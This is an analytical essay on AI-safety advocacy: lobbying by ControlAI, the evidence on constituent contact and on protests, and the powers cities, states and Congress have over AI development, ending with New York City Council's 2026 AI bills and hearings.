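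Other research suggests the opposite. According to work cited in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, US senators are about twice as responsive to shifts in public opinion in the two years before re-election. Perhaps senators have more reason to worry because their races attract more money and news coverage. A group that wants to use the threat of lost votes has to make it believable, which is difficult because fifty people who call about AI may well vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

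### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The nearest evidence on AI comes from ControlAI, and most of it concerns lawmakers' meetings with its paid staff. Ben and Severin reported in May 2025 that the campaign had 31 parliamentary supporters. A year later it had 125, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza (2026), whose organisation, Torchbearer Community, works with ControlAI and was founded partly by ControlAI staff. Ninety-three of the supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time policy advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and roughly 48.5% of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed up after a meeting.

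That rate doesn't measure the effect of the meetings, because some of the lawmakers might have signed without one. Lawmakers who reply to a stranger's e-mail about human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who delete it. If 30 in every 100 of those who agreed to meet would have signed after ControlAI just sent them the statement, the meetings would have won over another 18 or 19. That would still be a good result, but much less than half.

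This seems to be a real problem. A 48.5% rate across 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 must have come some other way. Some politicians signed by e-mail, or before the meeting properly began. The veterans experiment shows that a conversion rate can mislead. Legislators whom nobody had briefed cosponsored about one bill in six, so the advocate could have truthfully reported a similar success rate even if his meetings had changed nothing.

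Timing is a further complication, because ControlAI's access improved as public concern grew. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's effort in Parliament (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A peer asked to sign by another peer may do so for reasons that have little to do with a briefing.

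lgonza compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and finds that it recruited supporters about as fast as any of them, at some 94 a year. Zero Hour, a volunteer-heavy campaign for a climate and nature bill, managed about 45. This shows that ControlAI is efficient. But a comparison with other successful campaigns, on other subjects and with easier or harder requests, can't replace a control group. ControlAI started by writing to lawmakers cold, and could have written to a random half of them first, counted the signatures from both halves after a few months, and then written to the rest.

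lgonza also argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause, because nothing like this had happened in any country where it wasn't working. That is convincing up to a point. Without ControlAI there would have been no statement to sign, and it is hard to believe that a hundred politicians would have written their own. How many of them changed their minds is another question. The statement is also easier to accept than a ban. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national security, but what it asks the government to do is keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign it without departing from party policy.

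### What the constituents added

The e-mails the public sends through ControlAI are the only part of its campaign that directly tests constituent contact. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that these directly brought in five to ten signatures. If they had all gone to MPs, in equal numbers, each of the 650 would have received about 15, five times as many as it took in New Hampshire. Ten signatures would come from about 1.5% of MPs.

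The comparison is rough. Signing a statement about extinction takes more courage than voting for a smoking bill, and some MPs who agreed to a briefing may have done so because constituents had written. But the result is roughly what one would expect if British offices treat template e-mails as American ones do. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the two countries had sent over 160,000 messages by January 2026, but it doesn't report what the American messages achieved.

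### From signatures to law

Some of ControlAI's supporters have done more than sign a statement. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors, proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI models to shut down in an emergency. On September 8 he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says ControlAI drafted the bill. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Fewer people joined this request than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, so the campaign probably lost some supporters by asking for something firmer.

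The UK government declined to ban superintelligence, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It had also rejected the idea of a "kill switch". Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without government support. Such bills rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. They mostly serve to put pressure on ministers, and ControlAI has had much less access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

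These steps look more like a legislative subsidy than persuasion. Sobel was already a supporter when ControlAI helped him with the amendment, and few backbenchers have the staff to write a bill defining superintelligence. The bill also followed the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents involving Anthropic's models, so ControlAI can't take all the credit for it.

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which its staff testified. At least 15 Canadian MPs and senators have since signed a statement calling for an international ban, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* and the longer list in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs,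 so a count of supporters can depend heavily on one person.

There is less to report from the United States. By May 2026 ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices. Its head, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. The Sanders and Casar bill doesn't appear to be that draft, because it would also pause other advanced AI development, which Miotti's would leave alone. The House and Senate versions both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January.

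### Which findings apply to AI

Few voters treat AI as a priority, as with the issue in the Michigan bill. A state legislator may have had no calls about it, so twenty could stand out. But AI is constantly in the news and national politicians increasingly take sides on it, and Bergan expects calls to have less effect on publicised, polarising issues. The Michigan result therefore probably applies best to a state bill on something like what developers must publish, where many members have no fixed position. It applies poorly to Congress, and even less well to a treaty. Each of the experiments that changed votes took place before an upcoming vote, while a congressman who hears from 22 people in favour of a treaty has no vote on one coming up.

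The technical difficulty of AI matters less for callers than one might think. Callers in Michigan were told to give their name and urge support for the bill, and nobody expected them to know much about bullying. Technical difficulty matters a lot for volunteers who brief legislators, because legislators who can't judge a claim about AI have to judge the person making it. The veteran's experience suggests that an outsider starts at a disadvantage even with years of contacts. ControlAI's record suggests this may not always be true, but its staff brief politicians professionally and can cite a statement signed by Nobel laureates.

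A local volunteer would do better to find an aide who is already worried, as Blair's first contact was, and keep giving that person useful information. The aide can then take it to a boss who has reason to trust them, as the caucus staffer did in the veterans experiment. Calls from other constituents are more useful once there is a bill, and they should come from people who can explain in their own words why they want it passed.

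## Do protests help or harm the cause?

AI safety protests have been too small for anyone to measure their effect on policy. Research on other movements suggests that large, peaceful demonstrations can win votes and influence legislators, while violence tends to drive voters away. Disruptive groups sometimes make moderate ones more popular, but probably only if the public can tell the two apart. The public may find that hard with AI safety groups, since few people could name even one.

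### The demonstrations so far

AI safety protests were typically tiny until 2026. American ones had drawn about 25 people, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, and PauseAI drew a few dozen in London in the summer of 2025.

London had its first sizeable march on February 28, 2026. PauseAI's British organisation held it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussions afterwards.

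Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco four times between March and November. Reports disagree most about the size of the July 11 march. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* puts the crowd at about 350 without giving a source, and Financial Express puts it at about 400. Depending on the report, the July march was either slightly bigger than the March one or twice its size. For September 17, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, while Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported "dozens".

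Irreplaceable, a separate organisation that climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights organisations had founded that summer, called a national walkout on October 20. Rallies took place in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), but the one outside OpenAI's office drew only about two dozen people. Turnout there was low even though Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and National Nurses United.

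Stop the AI Race protested in San Francisco again on November 14. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports about 150 people there and, by the organiser's count, about 100 in Paris. PauseAI's British organisation also marched in London that month. Yeni Şafak reports only that "hundreds" took part, which doesn't show whether the crowd had grown since February.

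| Date in 2026 | Place | Main demand | Reported crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | Company heads publicly support a pause | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March 21 | San Francisco | Each company commits to pause if the others do | About 200 |
| July 11 | San Francisco | The same | Between just over 200 and 400 |
| September 17 | San Francisco | The city declares an AI emergency; a pause and a global treaty | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
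| October 20 | 50 US cities and campuses | A freeze on AI development and federal rules | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| November 14 | San Francisco, with rallies announced in about 20 cities | A US–China treaty against superintelligence | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris |
| November | London | A pause and tighter regulation | "Hundreds" |

The San Francisco crowds didn't grow during the year, even though alarm about AI did. After the Hugging Face break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, and in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning they reached 681, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The September march came about a week after that warning and was one of the smallest. The simplest explanation is that the two smallest protests fell on a Thursday and a Tuesday, while the three larger ones were on Saturdays. Turnout at a single march is a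 poor guide to how many people are worried, but a politician who sees 24 people on the local news may conclude that few are.

### What a crowd can change

The best evidence that rallies can change votes comes from a study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, the movement held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain doesn't depend on local politics, so the later differences probably came from the size of the rallies. In the dry places, the local movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought in well over one extra Republican vote, so the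 rallies must have affected people who didn't attend.

Hundreds of thousands of people took part that day, so it would be rash to apply the result to a rally of two dozen. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to absorb its supporters, while AI campaigners are trying to stay on good terms with both parties. Its rallies were in the home districts of the politicians whose votes changed, while Stop the AI Race has mostly marched where the companies are. A congressman in Pittsburgh learns little about his own voters from a march in San Francisco. Rallies in 20 cities are a better way to reach Congress, if enough people come to each.

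The Tea Party study also suggests that much of a rally's value lies in what people do afterwards. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives, Hindustan Times reports. A city group that collected names at a rally could ask those people to call their representatives when a bill came up.

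Politicians seem to care most about how many people protest and whether the protesters agree with each other. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected officials in Belgium television news reports of a demonstration, varying the number of protesters and how united, committed and respectable they seemed. Numbers and unity had the largest effects on how important the officials thought the issue was and what position they took. But the officials reported their opinions and intentions just after watching, and nobody checked how they voted later. The experiment also compared stronger and weaker versions of one protest, so it provides little evidence about whether a weak protest is worse than none.

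The easiest way for organisers to get a bigger crowd is to invite people who are angry about something else, but that makes the protest less united. At a march in London in February, PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, a lecturer talked about Apple's prices, and illustrators complained that AI was copying their work. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. According to Understanding AI, Phil Hazelden, a programmer worried about extinction, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and didn't want to lend support to what he saw as general left-wing hostility to big technology companies.

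Michaël Trazzi chose a narrower approach for Stop the AI Race in March. He wrote that he had looked for a request that company leaders and employees could support, rather than trying to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. The demand that each company pause if the others do attracted Sloan (2026), who admired its precision and says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march organised around the idea that AI is bad. Even so, the July marchers brought signs and complaints about rents, lost jobs and low-quality AI content, and a passer-by could easily have missed that there was a single demand.

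Trazzi counts one success with a company. In January 2026, four months after his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, a journalist asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part. Hassabis said, "I think so." The hunger strike may well have helped get people asking this question. But the answer committed him to very little, since he could wait for every competitor to move first. There is also no evidence that he would have answered differently a year earlier.

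### Peaceful protest, and the 3.5 percent rule

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests became about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more Democratic in presidential elections. When protesters started violence, news coverage and political speeches moved from civil rights towards crime and public order. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 pushed between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

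The peaceful protests worked best when the police or white vigilantes attacked the marchers, because the coverage then showed who was being violent. AI campaigners can't count on such attacks. In July, the San Francisco police closed streets so that the march could pass. Without a confrontation, a peaceful march has to attract attention by its size or novelty, and it soon loses its novelty if the same few hundred people walk past the same offices each time.

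Campaigners often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's figure that no movement fails once 3.5% of the population takes part. The climate group Extinction Rebellion used it in its early strategy, and one of the group's co-founders, Frieda Lurken, later helped found Pull the Plug. But the figure comes from campaigns to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. If enough people in such a campaign refuse to work or obey, the country can become impossible to govern, and soldiers may change sides. Persuading a legislature to pass an AI law is a different task, which can succeed with far fewer people or fail with far more if the other side is also organised.

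In 2020 Chenoweth published cautions about the 3.5% rule, including two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. The rule describes past campaigns and doesn't show that reaching 3.5% causes success, since huge crowds tend to form when a government is already collapsing. In the United States, 3.5% of the population would be about 12 million people. Even the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York, with up to a million people, fell far short of that share.

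### A march that waits for 100,000 people

MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty Max Blair gave his congressman's office, is inviting people to promise to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. It will schedule the march only once 100,000 people have promised, because small marches "can send the wrong message", according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*. Once the target is reached, everyone should get at least a month's notice, barring an emergency. If the target is never reached, MIRI will put its effort into something else.

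Economists call this an assurance contract. Suppose 100,000 people would each travel to Washington for a march of 100,000, but not for a march of 500. If each has to decide alone, they may all stay home, even though they would all have preferred the big march. A conditional promise removes the risk of turning up to a small march, because nobody has to go until enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

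The contract makes signing easy, but it doesn't convince people that the target is reachable. People who expect it to fail have little reason to sign, and a low total on the page encourages that expectation. When 711 people had signed, the page's designer wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* that he especially wanted to pass 1,000, which he thought was the minimum for visitors to take the idea seriously. By May 31, 2026, the date of the latest available count, 1,056 people had pledged and another 1,896 had asked to hear about marches. The pledges amounted to about 1% of the target after several months, and at that pace the march would be decades away. However, the count predates the alarm of July and September, and MIRI had not yet pushed the pledge hard.

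No one can enforce a promise to march. One reader said that, given a month's notice, he could attend less than half the time. A hundred thousand pledges might therefore produce a much smaller crowd, unless news that the march was going ahead drew people who hadn't signed. Several readers also objected to the page's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Some people who would gladly march against superintelligence don't believe that. The designer agreed that a protest this large would need broader appeal.

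Readers also argued about whether to start with a smaller march. One proposed a first target of 10,000 and cited Moscow in 2011, where one big rally showed people it was safe to attend the next. The designer replied that the first Moscow rally had at least 50,000 people. He expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and didn't want to ask famous supporters for the same favour twice.

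He may be right about the famous supporters, but the Tea Party evidence supports the reader's view. Its rallies took place in hundreds of places, most with crowds far below 100,000, and they left behind local organisations that kept working. A single march in Washington could show Congress that the concern is national, but it would be weaker evidence of concern in any one member's district. Another reader suggested a separate pledge for each city, which would combine the two ideas. If 300 people in Pittsburgh promised to march there once the total reached 300, the congressman would see his own constituents marching, and the organisers would have their names even if the Washington march never happened.

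### When radicals help moderates

Unlike the groups that march, Stop AI uses civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach with that of Extinction Rebellion and other radical British environmental groups. In February 2025, Stop AI protested outside OpenAI to demand that the company shut down, and said beforehand that at least six members would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Police arrested three people for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave the company's property, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Members later stood trial for blocking the company's doors, and in November 2025 their public defenders had Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, served with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

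Protesters who break the law could affect support for groups that never do. Researchers call this the radical flank effect, in which the actions of a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The policy writer Anton Leicht has warned that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Others hope that radicals make moderate groups look sensible by comparison.

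Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022 as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. The moderate group gained support when the radical one used extreme tactics, because it looked less radical by comparison. An extreme goal alone had no such effect. If the result holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might increase support for PauseAI, but its demand for a permanent ban would not.

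Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental group. The overall change was small, a few percentage points at most. People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests, so something else may explain part of the link. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Simpson worked on both.

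Social Change Lab, whose staff helped to write the Just Stop Oil study, argued in a 2025 report on AI that social movements might be particularly well suited to a technology that develops fast and unpredictably, and could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. The argument rests mostly on other movements, because there had been hardly any AI protest to study. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group, and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with raising the issue's profile, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy. Rogers also warned that violence can bring down a whole movement.

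The conditions that helped Friends of the Earth are mostly missing in AI. Britons already knew Friends of the Earth, and the M25 protests drew wide attention to Just Stop Oil. Stop AI and PauseAI are obscure, their names are easy to confuse, and both want to halt the technology. Rote Fahne News also lists both among the organisers of the July march. In the experiments, participants read about the moderates and the radicals separately, while someone watching that march would have seen one crowd. ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations, is probably the moderate group most likely to gain from the contrast, but nobody has surveyed the public to find out.

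Pull the Plug's tactics are more disruptive than a legal march but less disruptive than a blockade. The group has about 300 members and openly favours direct action. One member stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and gave a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and others interrupted a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. Such tactics let very few people get attention easily, and they seem less likely than a blocked road to anger the public. But a legislator can't tell from the likes how many came from constituents. An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry backs the group, and it may be embarrassed if the donor's name comes out.

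### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by a Stop AI activist. Stop AI had itself alerted the police and the company, fearing that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder it had recently expelled, might attack OpenAI. Kirchner disappeared after his expulsion and was still missing in July 2026. No attack took place, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

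In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home. The man accused of it had been active on PauseAI's Discord chat server, according to Fortune (2026). An account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI and Stop AI again condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member of either.

Critics replied that membership was irrelevant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the movement, told Fortune that young, anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in the same article against confusing groups that want to destroy technology violently with those that want regulation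 or a pause.

Lehane has an obvious interest in discrediting people who want to restrict his company, and the attacker's reading can't show why he acted. Many thousands of people have read the same book without hurting anyone. Weiss-Blatt's worry is still reasonable. If a group tells the public that a few companies may soon kill everyone, some listeners will wonder why they should limit themselves to peaceful protest. PauseAI's ban on illegal activity governs what members do at its events, but it has much less influence on a stranger who picks up the argument online. Whether or not the rhetoric contributed to this attack, groups that use it have a particular duty to explain why violence would be wrong and would make an international agreement harder to reach.

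The attack doesn't seem to have done the movement lasting damage. The July march was at least as large as the one in March, and PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply in late summer. But frightening news about AI drove that growth and could easily have hidden a loss of support. The violent protests Wasow studied involved far more people than this attack, which had one suspect, so his estimates can't be applied to it. The change in news coverage he describes is easier to see here. After the attack, Fortune introduced its readers to PauseAI and Stop AI as groups facing questions about violence, and some congressional aides probably first heard of them that way.

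## What can a city or a state do about AI development?

An American city can stop a company from building a data center, but it has almost no power over how the company trains a model. A state can pass laws that reach training, and Congress can override the state. The main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nobody | Training, use or buildings, but only as an opinion |
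| Hearing | Witnesses, if the council can issue subpoenas | Questions about anything, including training |
| Purchasing rules | Government agencies and their suppliers | The government's own use of AI |
| City ordinance on sale or use | Businesses operating in the city | Use |
| Land-use and utility permits | Builders | Buildings and their electricity |
| State statute | Companies that operate or sell in the state | Training, use and buildings, unless federal law overrides it |

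### Resolutions, hearings and purchasing

A resolution only states a council's opinion, so it can cover anything, even a treaty with China. Bloomington's ban on superintelligence is unenforceable, so for now it has much the same effect as a resolution. Campaigners at least learn which politicians support them, as with the resolution Max Blair wanted from Congress.

At a hearing, councilmembers can ask about things they have no power to regulate. Some councils can also force people to attend. New York's can issue a subpoena, an order to testify that a judge can enforce. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, used that power for the first time in September 2026, against Musk's AI company.

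Purchasing rules cover what a government's own agencies buy and how they use it. In November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, which creates an independent oversight office, sets mandatory standards for fairness and transparency, and requires a public list of every AI tool the city uses, according to StateScoop. One part of the package began as Menin's May 2024 bill on how agencies develop, buy and use AI that affects the public (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 926* (2024)). The city had already tried at least twice in six years to write rules for its own use of AI, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

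A city could go further and refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't, for example, publish its safety tests. That would affect training indirectly. But the developer could turn down the contract, and few cities buy enough AI for the loss to matter much. The rule could also face a legal challenge. Courts give governments more freedom as customers than as regulators, but in 2000 the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions.

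### Permits and state laws

Local governments have much more power over construction. A company can serve a model to people in Seattle from computers in Texas, but it needs the city's permission to put up a building in Seattle. States have let local governments control land use for about a century, and developers usually have to get zoning changes and building permits from local officials. Some cities, including Seattle, also own the electric utility.

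Land-use powers let a council regulate a data center's building but give it little control over what the computers inside do. A council can usually set conditions on noise, water, power and traffic. If it barred the owner from training models above a certain size, a court would probably see no connection with land use and strike down the condition.

State legislatures have a general power to protect health and safety, so they can regulate AI development itself, not only the buildings where it happens. California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier developers. States can also set terms for selling a product within their borders, even if that changes how companies make it elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs were raised in other states.

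A state could try the same with AI, by banning the sale of any model whose developer had skipped certain tests during training. But a company could still train a dangerous model and use it only internally. California is better placed than most states to prevent this, since several leading developers have their headquarters there, though their computers may be anywhere. The Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) says that governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state lines and national borders.

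### Home rule

The US Constitution gives cities no powers, so they depend on what their states allow. Under home rule, a state's constitution or laws let cities legislate on local matters without asking permission each time, as long as they don't contradict state law. New York State and Washington State both have home rule. A state can still preempt a city, which means barring it from making its own rules on a subject. It can do this explicitly or by regulating the subject so thoroughly that a court decides there is no room for local rules.

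Even under home rule, a city may lack the power to regulate ordinary things. When a reporter asked Menin about licence plates for electric bicycles, she said she supported registration but that only the state could legally require it, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills*. She had already proposed that the city ban the sale of certain AI models unless a human could shut them down. New York State has its own law on frontier developers, and a company would surely argue that this law prevents the city from passing a stricter one.

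SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, expressly overrides any local rule adopted since the start of that year on how those companies manage catastrophic risk. That probably rules out the pause that Michaël Trazzi asked San Francisco to enforce. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may have less legal power over frontier training than a small town has over a data center.

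### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt the states in much the same way, but as of December 2026 it had not done so for AI in general. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

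In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

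Colorado was the task force's first target, and the state cut back its law five weeks after the suit began, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). Colorado had already postponed the law, which dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, so the suit may only have sped up changes the state would have made anyway. No court is known to have ruled on the order or on the claim that Colorado's law was unlawful. Even without a ruling, the threat of a suit can discourage new bills, because legislators have to allow for the cost of defending them.

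The most detailed attempt in Congress to override state AI laws came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over anything that happens once a model is in use (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). For example, a state could still have acted against a company whose chatbot harmed a child, but it couldn't have told the company how to train the chatbot. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also have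 "federalized" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which critics saw as practically the same as abolishing them.

In exchange, the draft would have required companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and let independent auditors check every six months whether they were following them. Catastrophic risks meant death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million per day. These duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

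Labour unions and prominent AI safety groups rejected the House draft, which would preempt some state AI laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had acted as a safeguard while Congress stalled, and called restricting them "a generational mistake" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). His organisation also ran advertisements against Trahan.

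In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks the safety groups should have considered the draft more fairly. The draft would have made the most ambitious state laws national and easier to enforce, and the advertisements ignored this. He worries that politicians who might accept such a trade will now keep quiet. But he concedes that the draft would almost certainly not have passed, and that the groups had a reason to refuse it, since they expected better terms later.

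*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. If it passed, a local group could keep asking its state legislature for a stricter law. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill.

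### New York's ten bills

Menin announced her AI safety bills on September 25, 2026. There are ten, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. She told Fortune that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons, while AI has very little regulation. She had taught a course at Columbia University on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act.

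The best-known proposal would make it illegal to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human could shut them down. The validators would assess safety, performance, privacy and unequal effects on different groups. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* gives a maximum penalty of $25,000 per instance. The total would be trivial for a frontier developer if each model counted as one instance, but enormous if each user counted as one.

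Other bills would protect employees and some contractors who report dangers to the public, and give 25% of any penalty to the person whose complaint led to it. People harmed by a foreseeable misuse of AI could sue a company that had failed to take reasonable precautions. Companies would have to disclose certain safety incidents. Further bills covered chatbots' handling of personal data and unauthorised AI depictions of public officials.

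On October 5 all 51 Council members met as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, including BetaNYC's director, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings by video.

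None of the five company heads Menin invited came, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after her office warned of subpoenas, and Meta sent one too. Menin asked them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether it was 1% or 20% because neither was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer also told the Council that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that humans could keep it under control. Campaigners could quote that statement to the company for years, though the Council's bills would barely touch training. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), company representatives were open to some of the Council's suggestions.

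SpaceXAI ignored the subpoena until the Council threatened to go to court, and then testified by video on October 16. The second hearing was largely about sexualised images. A former employee, Devin Kim, testified that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, and Menin said she had seen within seconds how its Grok tool could produce such images with her face (EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*). She said the company's testimony was not credible. Councilmembers can check such a complaint on a phone, which may be why it led to a sharper confrontation than the risk of extinction did.

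On the day of that second hearing, the Council was still considering all ten bills. Carmen de la Rosa, who chairs its technology committee, promised to keep pushing for legislation. On November 12 the Council voted 44 to 5 to pass another of Menin's bills, which bans companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* (Berg, 2026) reports that New York was the second city to do this. The law covers how shops and apps use algorithms, a subject much more familiar to cities than AI development.

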